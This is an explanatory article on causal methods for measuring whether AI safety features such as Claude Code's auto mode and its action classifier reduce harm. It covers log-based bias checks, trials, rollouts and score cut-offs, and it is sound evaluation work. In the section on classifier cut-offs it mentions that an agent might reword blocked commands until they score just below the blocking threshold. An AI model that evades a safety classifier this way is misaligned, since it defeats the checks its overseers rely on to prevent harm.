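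The range is wider for small subgroups because sampling error adds to the uncertainty from hidden bias. At a Γ of 1.2, the range for experienced users is −6.6 to −1.8 per 1,000 when 95% sampling error is included. With a hundredth of the data, it would be −12.4 to 3.3.

A limit on hidden confounding that is reasonable for users as a whole may be too low for some of them. If the company analyzes new and experienced users together, carefulness shifts the odds of adoption by a factor of only about 1.6, because it doesn't affect new users' choices. An analyst who applied that figure to experienced users would wrongly conclude that the feature helps them.

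### Comparing hidden traits with recorded ones

Omitted-variable bounds start from the standard formula for the bias that a missing trait causes in a linear regression:

bias = effect of the trait on harm × difference in the trait between adopters and non-adopters

Carelessness adds 8 cases of harm per 1,000, and the careless share is 50 percentage points lower among experienced adopters, so the bias is 8 × (−0.5) = −4 per 1,000. The analyst knows neither number and has to judge how large each could be.

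Many analysts measure how strongly a hidden trait is related to adoption and to harm by the share of variation it explains in each. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents one such measure, the robustness value, alongside the E-value. The robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both adoption and harm that a hidden trait would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. In the invented example, it is 0.9% for new users and 1.8% for experienced ones.

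Percentages of variation explained are hard to interpret when harm is rare. Carefulness explains 20% of the variation in adoption among experienced users. It explains only 0.13% of the variation in harm, because even most careless users suffer none, but that is still enough to create the entire apparent benefit.

To judge whether a hidden trait could be strong enough to overturn the result, analysts compare it with recorded traits. They leave out a recorded trait, measure its links with adoption and harm, and ask whether a hidden trait's links could be as strong, or several times as strong. VanderWeele and Ding similarly suggest calculating what the E-value would be for each recorded trait if it had been left out.

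How robust the result looks depends on which traits the log happens to record. In the invented example, the only recorded trait is experience, and adjusting for it moves the overall estimate from −2.75 to −2.8 per 1,000. Carefulness, which is not recorded, biases the estimate by 1.6, or 32 times as much as experience does, so more than half of the reported benefit is false. The estimate still looks robust when experience is the benchmark, because a hidden trait would have to matter 56 times as much to erase it, which sounds very unlikely.

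De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, object that no theory connects the strength of recorded confounders to the strength of hidden ones, even with unlimited data. In one of the Facebook campaigns described earlier, the missing information mattered far more than all the recorded variables combined, which supports their objection. Benchmarking is more convincing if the company has asked users why they chose the feature and recorded their main reasons.

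### Using a failed negative control to set the range

A negative control, an outcome the feature doesn't influence, can replace some of the guesswork about hidden confounding. Pasting a secret into a prompt is one such outcome. Among experienced users, 15 per 1,000 adopters did this, compared with 25 per 1,000 non-adopters. If chance and recording errors can't explain the gap, hidden traits must explain it. Under the marginal sensitivity model, this requires a Γ of at least 25 ÷ 15 = 1.67. The apparent benefit could vanish at that same value, so the company can't dismiss confounding of that strength as implausible.

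This sets a minimum for Γ but not a maximum, and the traits that affect pasting may affect harm more or less strongly. To get a range, the company can assume that the bias in the harm ratio is the ratio for pasted secrets raised to a power k. If k is 1, hidden traits change both outcomes by the same percentage. The corrected ratio for experienced users is then:

corrected harm ratio = 0.6 ÷ 0.6ᵏ

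For experienced users, values of k between 0.5 and 1.5 give a corrected ratio between 0.77 and 1.29, so the feature could do anything from reducing harm by 23% to increasing it by 29%. For new users, the rates of pasted secrets differ by no more than about 5%, and the same values of k give a corrected ratio between 0.70 and 0.81, or between about 0.64 and 0.88 after allowing for sampling error in the harm figures. So only the benefit for new users holds across this range of k. This conclusion is correct, and it is the opposite of what the E-values suggested.

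The company still has to justify both the control and its range for k. If it had a valid control exposure, such as the login setting, it could estimate k instead of guessing.

### Measuring the bias with a small trial

A randomized trial can measure hidden bias directly. Suppose the company randomly assigns the feature to some experienced users. The trial estimates the feature's true effect on them, and subtracting this from the log's estimate shows roughly how large the bias is. The log has 400,000 experienced accounts, but a trial with about 18,000 would have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 4 per 1,000.

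De Bartolomeis and colleagues use a trial to test values of Γ. For each value, they calculate the range of effects consistent with the log, and they reject the value if the trial's estimate falls outside that range by more than chance would explain. The smallest value they can't reject is a lower bound on the hidden confounding. They compare this bound with the critical value, the Γ at which the log could no longer support the finding.

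They tried this on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran both a trial and an observational study of hormone therapy. When the observational data included women who had already used the therapy for up to 20 years, the lower bound on confounding for heart disease was 1.224, above the critical value of 1.164, so they flagged the study as too confounded. Among women who had not used it before, the lower bound was 1.009 and the critical value 1.017, so they did not flag the heart disease result. They flagged the stroke result in both analyses.

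The lower bound can be well below the true confounding. In the invented example, the true Γ is 3, but even a perfect trial would give a bound of 1.67 for experienced users, because careful users suffer some harm too. The test also measures only the average effect, so it can't detect biases that cancel out between subgroups.

*Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for that case. The analyst uses the log to predict the effect for each trial participant, then subtracts that prediction from a noisy but unbiased estimate based on the participant's outcome and assignment. If the differences tend to go in the same direction for participants with similar traits, the log is probably biased for people like them. The analyst then raises the amount of bias the test allows until it no longer rejects, which gives a lower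 bound on the largest bias in any subgroup.

The researchers tested this by adding artificial biases to data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. In one version, the biases in 12 subgroups roughly canceled out overall, but the test still detected a maximum bias close to the true maximum. In the Women's Health Initiative, a bias of 0.32 on the study's scale would have explained away the apparent heart benefit for younger women close to menopause. The new test detected a bias of at least 0.25, and a test of averages detected only 0.11, so neither overturned the finding.

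This rule can make two kinds of error when applied to a safety feature. For experienced users in the invented example, the bias equals the apparent benefit, so a lower bound on the bias that allows for chance will usually be slightly smaller than the benefit, and the false finding will pass. The company should therefore also report the trial's own estimate. For new users, the rule could discard a correct finding, because their apparent benefit is only 2 per 1,000 and the largest bias anywhere is 4 per 1,000. Running the test separately among new users avoids this second error.

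Both methods assume that people with the same recorded traits respond to the feature the same way in the trial as in ordinary use. If trial participants check the agent's work more carefully because they know the company is watching, the analyst may mistake that difference for confounding. A trial also can't measure bias for users it leaves out. If it covers only personal accounts, the estimate from the logs for enterprise customers could be wrong by any amount.

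## Experiments and rollouts that do not depend on users' choices

A company controls its own software, so it can use a random number, a date or a score to influence who gets a safety feature instead of leaving the choice entirely to users. The table lists five designs that do this, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Design | Groups compared | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized holdout | A random group without the feature, and everyone else with it | Average effect |
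| Randomized default | Random groups for whom the feature starts on or off | Effect on people who keep whichever default they get |
| Randomized prompt | Random groups who do or don't see a suggestion to adopt | Effect on people who adopt because of the prompt |
| Staggered rollout | Users who have the feature, and users who will get it later | Effect on the users moved so far |
| Score cut-off | Cases just above and just below the score at which the feature acts | Effect on borderline cases |

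### Randomized holdouts

In a randomized holdout, the company gives the feature to everyone except a random group. The difference in harm between the two groups estimates the average effect. If users can turn the feature off, dividing this difference by the share who keep it on gives the effect on those users, as in Twitter's experiments.

The holdout can be small. In the invented example, serious harm affects 8 in 1,000 new users without the feature and 6 in 1,000 with it. If the company withheld the feature from a random 16,000 of its 600,000 new users and gave it to the rest, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

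Randomization doesn't fix errors or gaps in the log, so the company should still grade a random sample of sessions from both groups and follow everyone who was present at the start. If colleagues share databases, the company should randomize whole organizations. This requires more accounts because colleagues tend to have similar risks. With 20 accounts per organization and a correlation of 0.01 between colleagues' outcomes, the sample would have to be 19% larger.

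### Randomized prompts and defaults

An encouragement design randomizes a prompt or a default that makes adoption more likely, but leaves the choice to the user. Let G be 1 for users who see a prompt and 0 for the rest. As before, Z is adoption and Y is harm. There are four kinds of user:

- Some adopt the feature with or without the prompt.
- Some never adopt it.
- Some adopt it only if they see the prompt. These are the persuaded users, or "compliers" in the literature.
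- Some adopt it only if they don't see the prompt, perhaps because the prompt annoys them. The literature calls them "defiers".

The prompt doesn't change what the first two kinds do, so it shouldn't change their harm either. If there are no defiers, the whole difference in harm between the groups comes from the persuaded users:

difference in harm = share persuaded × effect on persuaded users

difference in adoption = share persuaded

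Dividing the first line by the second gives the effect on persuaded users:

effect = {E[Y | G = 1] − E[Y | G = 0]} ÷ {E[Z | G = 1] − E[Z | G = 0]}

Statisticians call G an instrumental variable, or instrument, and the result a local average treatment effect.

In the invented example, one sixth of new users adopt the feature on their own, and the harm rate among all new users is 7.67 per 1,000. Suppose a prompt raises adoption by 10 percentage points and harm falls by 0.2 per 1,000. The estimated effect of the feature is then −0.2 ÷ 0.10 = −2 per 1,000, which is the true effect. The feature does nothing for experienced users, so the prompt leaves their harm rate unchanged and the estimate is zero. Carefulness does not influence who sees the prompt, although it still influences who adopts the feature.

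The method assumes that the company randomly chooses who sees the prompt, that the prompt changes adoption, that there are no defiers, and that one user's prompt doesn't affect another user's harm. It also assumes that the prompt affects harm only by changing adoption (the exclusion restriction). That assumption can easily fail, because a prompt that mentions deleted databases may make people more careful even if they ignore the suggestion. If that extra care prevented 0.1 cases per 1,000, the estimate would be −0.3 ÷ 0.10 = −3. With a default that raised adoption by 80 points, the same direct effect would distort the estimate much less, giving −1.7 ÷ 0.80 = −2.1. To reduce the problem, the company can show both groups the same warning and vary only the offer to switch the feature on.

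Defaults can violate the exclusion restriction too. In an example from Milli and colleagues, people who turn off friend suggestions may already have built a network from the early ones, so they don't behave like people who never had suggestions. Similarly, a developer who turns off auto mode after a week may have lost the habit of reading permission prompts.

The persuaded users may also differ from everyone else. Suppose new users are evenly split between careful and careless, and the feature cuts harm from 4 to 3 per 1,000 among the careful ones and from 12 to 9 among the careless ones. If 80% of the people who respond to the prompt are careful, the experiment would give an effect of −1.4 per 1,000 instead of the average effect of −2. Changing the default usually gives a result closer to the average effect because it changes more people's choices.

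The main drawback of a weak prompt is that it requires a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in harm rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ d² accounts, where p is the harm rate in the comparison group.

| New users in the invented example | Change in adoption | Change in harm, per 1,000 | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
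| Prompt | 10 points | −0.2 | 3 million |
| Default | 80 points | −1.6 | 47,000 |
| Feature on for all or for none | 100 points | −2 | 31,000 |

The prompt changes one eighth as many people's use of the feature as the default does, so an experiment with it needs 64 times as many accounts. With only 600,000 new users, the company could use the prompt to study a common, milder harm but not serious harm.

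The grf software can estimate subgroup effects from such experiments with an instrumental forest, the method behind the earlier study of mothers with a third child. For users with recorded traits x, it estimates:

effect at x = Cov(Y, G | X = x) ÷ Cov(Z, G | X = x)

With a randomized prompt, this is the same ratio as before, calculated among similar users. The forest would estimate effects of −2 for new users and 0 for experienced ones, given enough data. In subgroups that ignore the prompt, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is unreliable.

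### Staggered rollouts

Companies often release a feature in stages. If they randomize the order, users who are still waiting form a fair comparison group, and everyone eventually gets the feature. But the comparison ends when the last group receives it, so the company learns little about long-term effects.

The analyst should compare users who have just received the feature only with users who are still waiting for it. In a hypothetical rollout, every group would have 8 cases of harm per 1,000 each month without the feature, which prevents 1 case per 1,000 in a group's first month with it and 3 in the second. The first group gets the feature in month one and the second group gets it in month two. In month two, harm falls from 8 to 7 in the second group and from 7 to 5 in the first. Using the first group as the comparison gives an estimated effect of −1 − (−2) = 1, so the feature appears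 to increase harm.

If the rollout order isn't random, the company has to assume parallel trends, as in difference-in-differences. Anthropic rolled out auto mode in Claude Code by subscription plan, starting with the Team plan on March 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), Max subscribers could use it from April 16, but only with the Opus 4.7 model. The Pro plan followed in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). A fall in harm on the Max plan after April 16 could therefore have come from people switching models to get auto mode.

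The feature itself also changed during the period of Anthropic's original comparison of flagged sessions. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) show that the company improved the classifier's detection of leaked data on May 28 and reduced its reasoning about routine actions on June 2. An estimate from those months is therefore an average over several versions of auto mode.

### Claude Code's change of default

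On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). This was a natural experiment because something other than users' decisions changed who had the feature. Anthropic did not randomize the change, so the experiment's value depends on the comparison group.

Comparing auto mode sessions with manual sessions after August 14 would still be subject to selection bias, because users could switch back to manual mode. Comparing all eligible accounts before and after that date is better, since it doesn't depend on who switched, but other changes around the same time could also have affected harm. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) reports that newer models could now overwrite an existing file without reading it first, which might increase accidental damage. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) lists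 a fix that stopped parts of shell commands from being hidden from permission checks, which might reduce harm in either mode.

Users who had pinned a different default kept it, so they could serve as a comparison group. They received the same software updates, but they had chosen their setting, perhaps because they were unusually careful or wanted no checks at all. They might also have seen a one-time offer to switch. The analyst should therefore group accounts by their settings before the August 7 announcement, compare how harm changed in each group, and check that the groups' earlier trends were similar.

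An account with no pinned default may still not have moved to the new default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the Claude Code extension for the VS Code editor saves certain modes a user picked earlier. The desktop app saves a mode for each folder. The new default also required a recent version of the software. The analyst should use the rules in force to define who was eligible, then measure how much adoption rose. Keeping only accounts that updated quickly or stayed in auto mode would bring back self-selection.

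Enterprise and API customers are a better comparison group in one respect, because their plan determined their default. Anthropic at first left auto mode as an option for them. In an invented example, adoption rises from 20% to 80% on the plans whose default changed and stays at 20% on the Enterprise plan. Harm falls from 8 to 6.6 per 1,000 accounts on the plans that changed and from 9 to 8.8 on the Enterprise plan. The difference between these changes is −1.4 − (−0.2) = −1.2 per 1,000, and dividing it by the 60-point rise in adoption gives an effect of −2 per 1,000.

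This calculation requires parallel trends between customers who do different work under different rules. A company could test this on data from several months before August. The company would also need comparable logs for both groups, but enterprise accounts are often missing from the data that companies are allowed to analyze. API traffic is a worse match, since much of it may come from automated programs with no person to approve actions. An earlier change also complicates the comparison. A week before the new default, Anthropic stopped counting the classifier's work toward usage limits on the plans that later moved to it, which gave their users more capacity and another reason to try auto mode.

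The same log may contain a smaller natural experiment. Anthropic sometimes turns auto mode off temporarily on its servers, and sessions that would have started in auto mode then start under manual approval. Users don't choose when this happens, so if the log records these periods, the analyst can compare sessions that began just before a shutdown with sessions that began during it. But the comparison would be unfair if Anthropic had turned auto mode off because of a fault that also affected the agent, and it would cover only short-term effects.

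Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how the August change affected harm. As of its October 22 update, Anthropic still planned to notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default. Changing the default for those organizations in a random order would provide a much stronger comparison than any described above.

### Cut-offs in a classifier's score

Some safety features turn on when a classifier's score passes a threshold. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below that threshold. These cases should be almost identical, so a sudden change in later harm at the threshold is probably an effect of the feature.

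*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this method to study 412 million Facebook comments by American adults from June to August 2022. Facebook's classifier gave each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score was above one threshold, and deleted it and warned the author if the score was above a higher one.

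The researchers took the first comment in each thread, or by each user, that scored within 0.05 of a threshold, and gave more weight to comments close to it. The score didn't fully determine what happened. User reports could lead to deletion below the threshold, and other systems could spare comments above it. The researchers therefore used the same kind of ratio as for a prompt:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted

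For example, if the share deleted rose from 20% to 70% at the threshold and later violations fell by 0.05 per user, the estimated effect of deletion would be −0.05 ÷ 0.50 = −0.10 violations per user.

The table shows the results for threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, and for users with no recent violations. An "intervention" means that Facebook hid or deleted a later comment.

| Outcome after a deletion | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Average just below the threshold |
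|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments in the thread | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 | 27.7 |
| Later interventions in the thread | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 | 1.5 |
| User's posts and comments over 7 days | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 | 13 |
| Interventions against the user over 7 days | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 | 0.23 |

Interventions in short threads also fell by 0.88 when the researchers excluded the original commenter, so deletion seems to have influenced other people too. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no clear effect anywhere.

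After 28 days, users with a deleted comment still had 0.19 fewer interventions, while the effect on how much they posted was no longer statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion discouraged rule-breaking for longer than it discouraged commenting. The evidence for lower rule-breaking is good, but the evidence that posting recovered is weaker, because the 28-day interval for posts and comments (−10.1 to 6.1) still includes a reduction as large as the first week's.

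The study also uses Facebook's own enforcement as its outcome, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have improved. Because comments just below the deletion threshold were often hidden, the study compares deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing.

A company could apply the design to an agent if a classifier scored each of its actions and the log kept the scores. The agent might respond to a block by rewording the command until it scored just below the threshold, so many of the actions on that side of the comparison would be retries. Using only the first action near the threshold in each session avoids this. The result would still apply only to borderline actions, and would not show how much harm the feature prevents by blocking the most dangerous ones, which score far above the threshold.

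### Combining a small experiment with a large log

A large log gives a more precise estimate than a small experiment, but its estimate can have hidden bias that the experiment avoids. Averaging the two estimates according to their precision is a mistake, because standard errors don't measure that bias. For experienced users in the invented example, the log gives an effect of −4 per 1,000 with a standard error of 0.3. A trial with 18,000 accounts might give 0 with a standard error of 1.4. The weighted average would be −3.8, almost the same as the log's estimate.

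A better method uses the trial to estimate the log's bias and assumes that the bias follows a simple pattern. Suppose the effects estimated from the log are −5 for experienced users on one plan and −3 for those on another, and the trial shows that the average bias for experienced users is −4. If the bias is the same on both plans, the corrected effects are −1 and 1. The difference between the plans still comes from the log, so the corrected effects are wrong if the bias differs by plan.

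For features that change a model's replies, a company can add a third source of data. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider users who choose between language models, so that each model's ratings depend partly on who chose it. Their method has two steps:

1. Run a small experiment that assigns models at random, and use it to learn r(x, m), the average outcome when the context is x and the reply is m.
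2. Replay stored contexts through each model and average r(x, m) over the replies it generates.

They prove that the experiment and the replays are enough to determine how well each model would do. The log isn't needed, though it can make the estimates more precise. The same approach could compare a model with and without a safety feature. The experiment would show which replies lead to harm, and the replays would show how often each version produces them.

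The proof assumes that replays match what the deployed model would have written and resemble replies seen in the experiment. It also assumes that hidden traits of the user affect the reply only through the recorded context. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict the method to a single round, because in a longer exchange the user's hidden traits influence each new message. The method therefore suits a chatbot's answer to one question better than a coding agent's work over several hours. They tested six ways of using the three sources, and none was best in every setting. Performance depended on the size of the experiment and on how well patterns in the log matched the outcome of interest.

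### Logging what the system could have done

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so ordinary use already contains many small experiments. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose that each interaction's log also record an item the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one shown. They call these records "logged counterfactual exposures".

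If the probabilities aren't available, the company can estimate them by generating several more replies to the same message. For example, a user in distress might receive a reply with a crisis hotline, and seven of ten further replies might also include one. The analyst then estimates that the user had a 70% chance of seeing the hotline. A user who saw it counts 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times, and a similar user who didn't counts 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3 times. The analyst compares the weighted groups to estimate the effect of the hotline replies. Messages for which all the replies include a hotline can't be used in this estimate, because there are no replies without one to compare.

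This works even if users have hidden traits that affect both what they write and what happens to them, because only the model's randomness determines which reply they see. The earlier study of refusals relied on the same randomness but adjusted for the content of the user's first message, whereas resampling estimates the probability directly.

The estimate includes the effect of everything that tends to come with the hotline number, so if replies that give the number are also longer and warmer, the analyst can't attribute the whole effect to the number. Athey and colleagues argue that this combined effect is still the relevant one for a company deciding whether to steer its system toward such replies. The method can't evaluate a setting that users switch on themselves unless the company also randomizes the setting. It also requires the original context and the same version of the model.

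For a feature that blocks actions, the company can record which actions in a holdout the classifier would have blocked. Suppose the feature affects harm only by blocking actions, and the classifier would intervene in 10% of new users' accounts. If harm in those accounts falls from 40 to 20 per 1,000, that produces the full reduction of 2 per 1,000 among all new users. The company could then compare only those accounts, following each from its first actual or would-be block. It would need about 15,000 new users' accounts per group instead of 31,000, and would compare about 1,500 of them. This comparison would miss any effects that occur without a block, such as developers paying less attention.

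### The ethics of withholding a safety feature

Random assignment can expose people to harm that the company could have prevented. Milli and colleagues note that critics have long objected to online experiments with little oversight or user consent. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that leaving some users unmoderated may hurt other people, and that malicious users could exploit the lack of moderation. Experiments on coding agents raise a similar problem, since the owner of a shared database may never have agreed to the experiment.

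One reply is that the company often doesn't know whether the feature helps. Auto mode could make a developer who reads every command carefully less safe, so giving it to everyone is also risky. This argument weakens as evidence accumulates. It is also much less persuasive for features meant to prevent suicide, where a better estimate may not justify even one preventable death.

The company can also compare the harm from an experiment with the harm from a wrong decision. In the invented example, a holdout of 16,000 new users would lead to about 32 cases of harm that the feature could have prevented. If the company relied on the log instead, it would extend the feature to experienced users and leave 1,000 preventable cases among new users. But the people in the holdout would face the risk while others benefit, so a lower total number of cases doesn't settle whether the company may expose them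 to that risk without their consent.

Randomizing prompts avoids much of this objection, because everyone can still use the feature. For parental controls, a company could randomize reminders to link accounts without withholding alerts from any family that wants them. But if the harm is rare and the prompt has little effect on who uses the feature, the experiment needs a sample of millions. A randomized default also leaves the choice to users, but many people never change a default, so the company remains partly responsible for what happens to them. Phased rollouts are easiest to justify when the company can't serve everyone at once, since some users would have to wait anyway.

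A stopping rule keeps an experiment from running long after the answer is clear. The company has to set the rule in advance, because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, a useless feature has about a 14% chance of appearing to have an effect at some point. One common rule lowers the threshold to about 1.6% at each check. An independent committee can apply the rule so that people with a stake in the feature don't decide when to stop.

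Stopping rules offer limited protection when harm is rare. A third of the way through the hypothetical holdout, the company would expect about 43 harmful cases among the 16,000 users without the feature, compared with 32 if they had it. Chance could produce that difference. The company can also monitor milder incidents, which occur more often, and exclude accounts with access to critical systems from the holdout at the start.

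Recording which of the holdout's commands the feature would have blocked creates a more direct obligation to intervene. If the classifier identifies a command as catastrophic before it runs, the company knows about a specific danger and can stop it. The company could block such commands in both groups and randomize only the rest, which protects people but excludes the worst harm from the estimate. It could instead run the classifier on the holdout's sessions after they end, which preserves the comparison but leaves those users unprotected.
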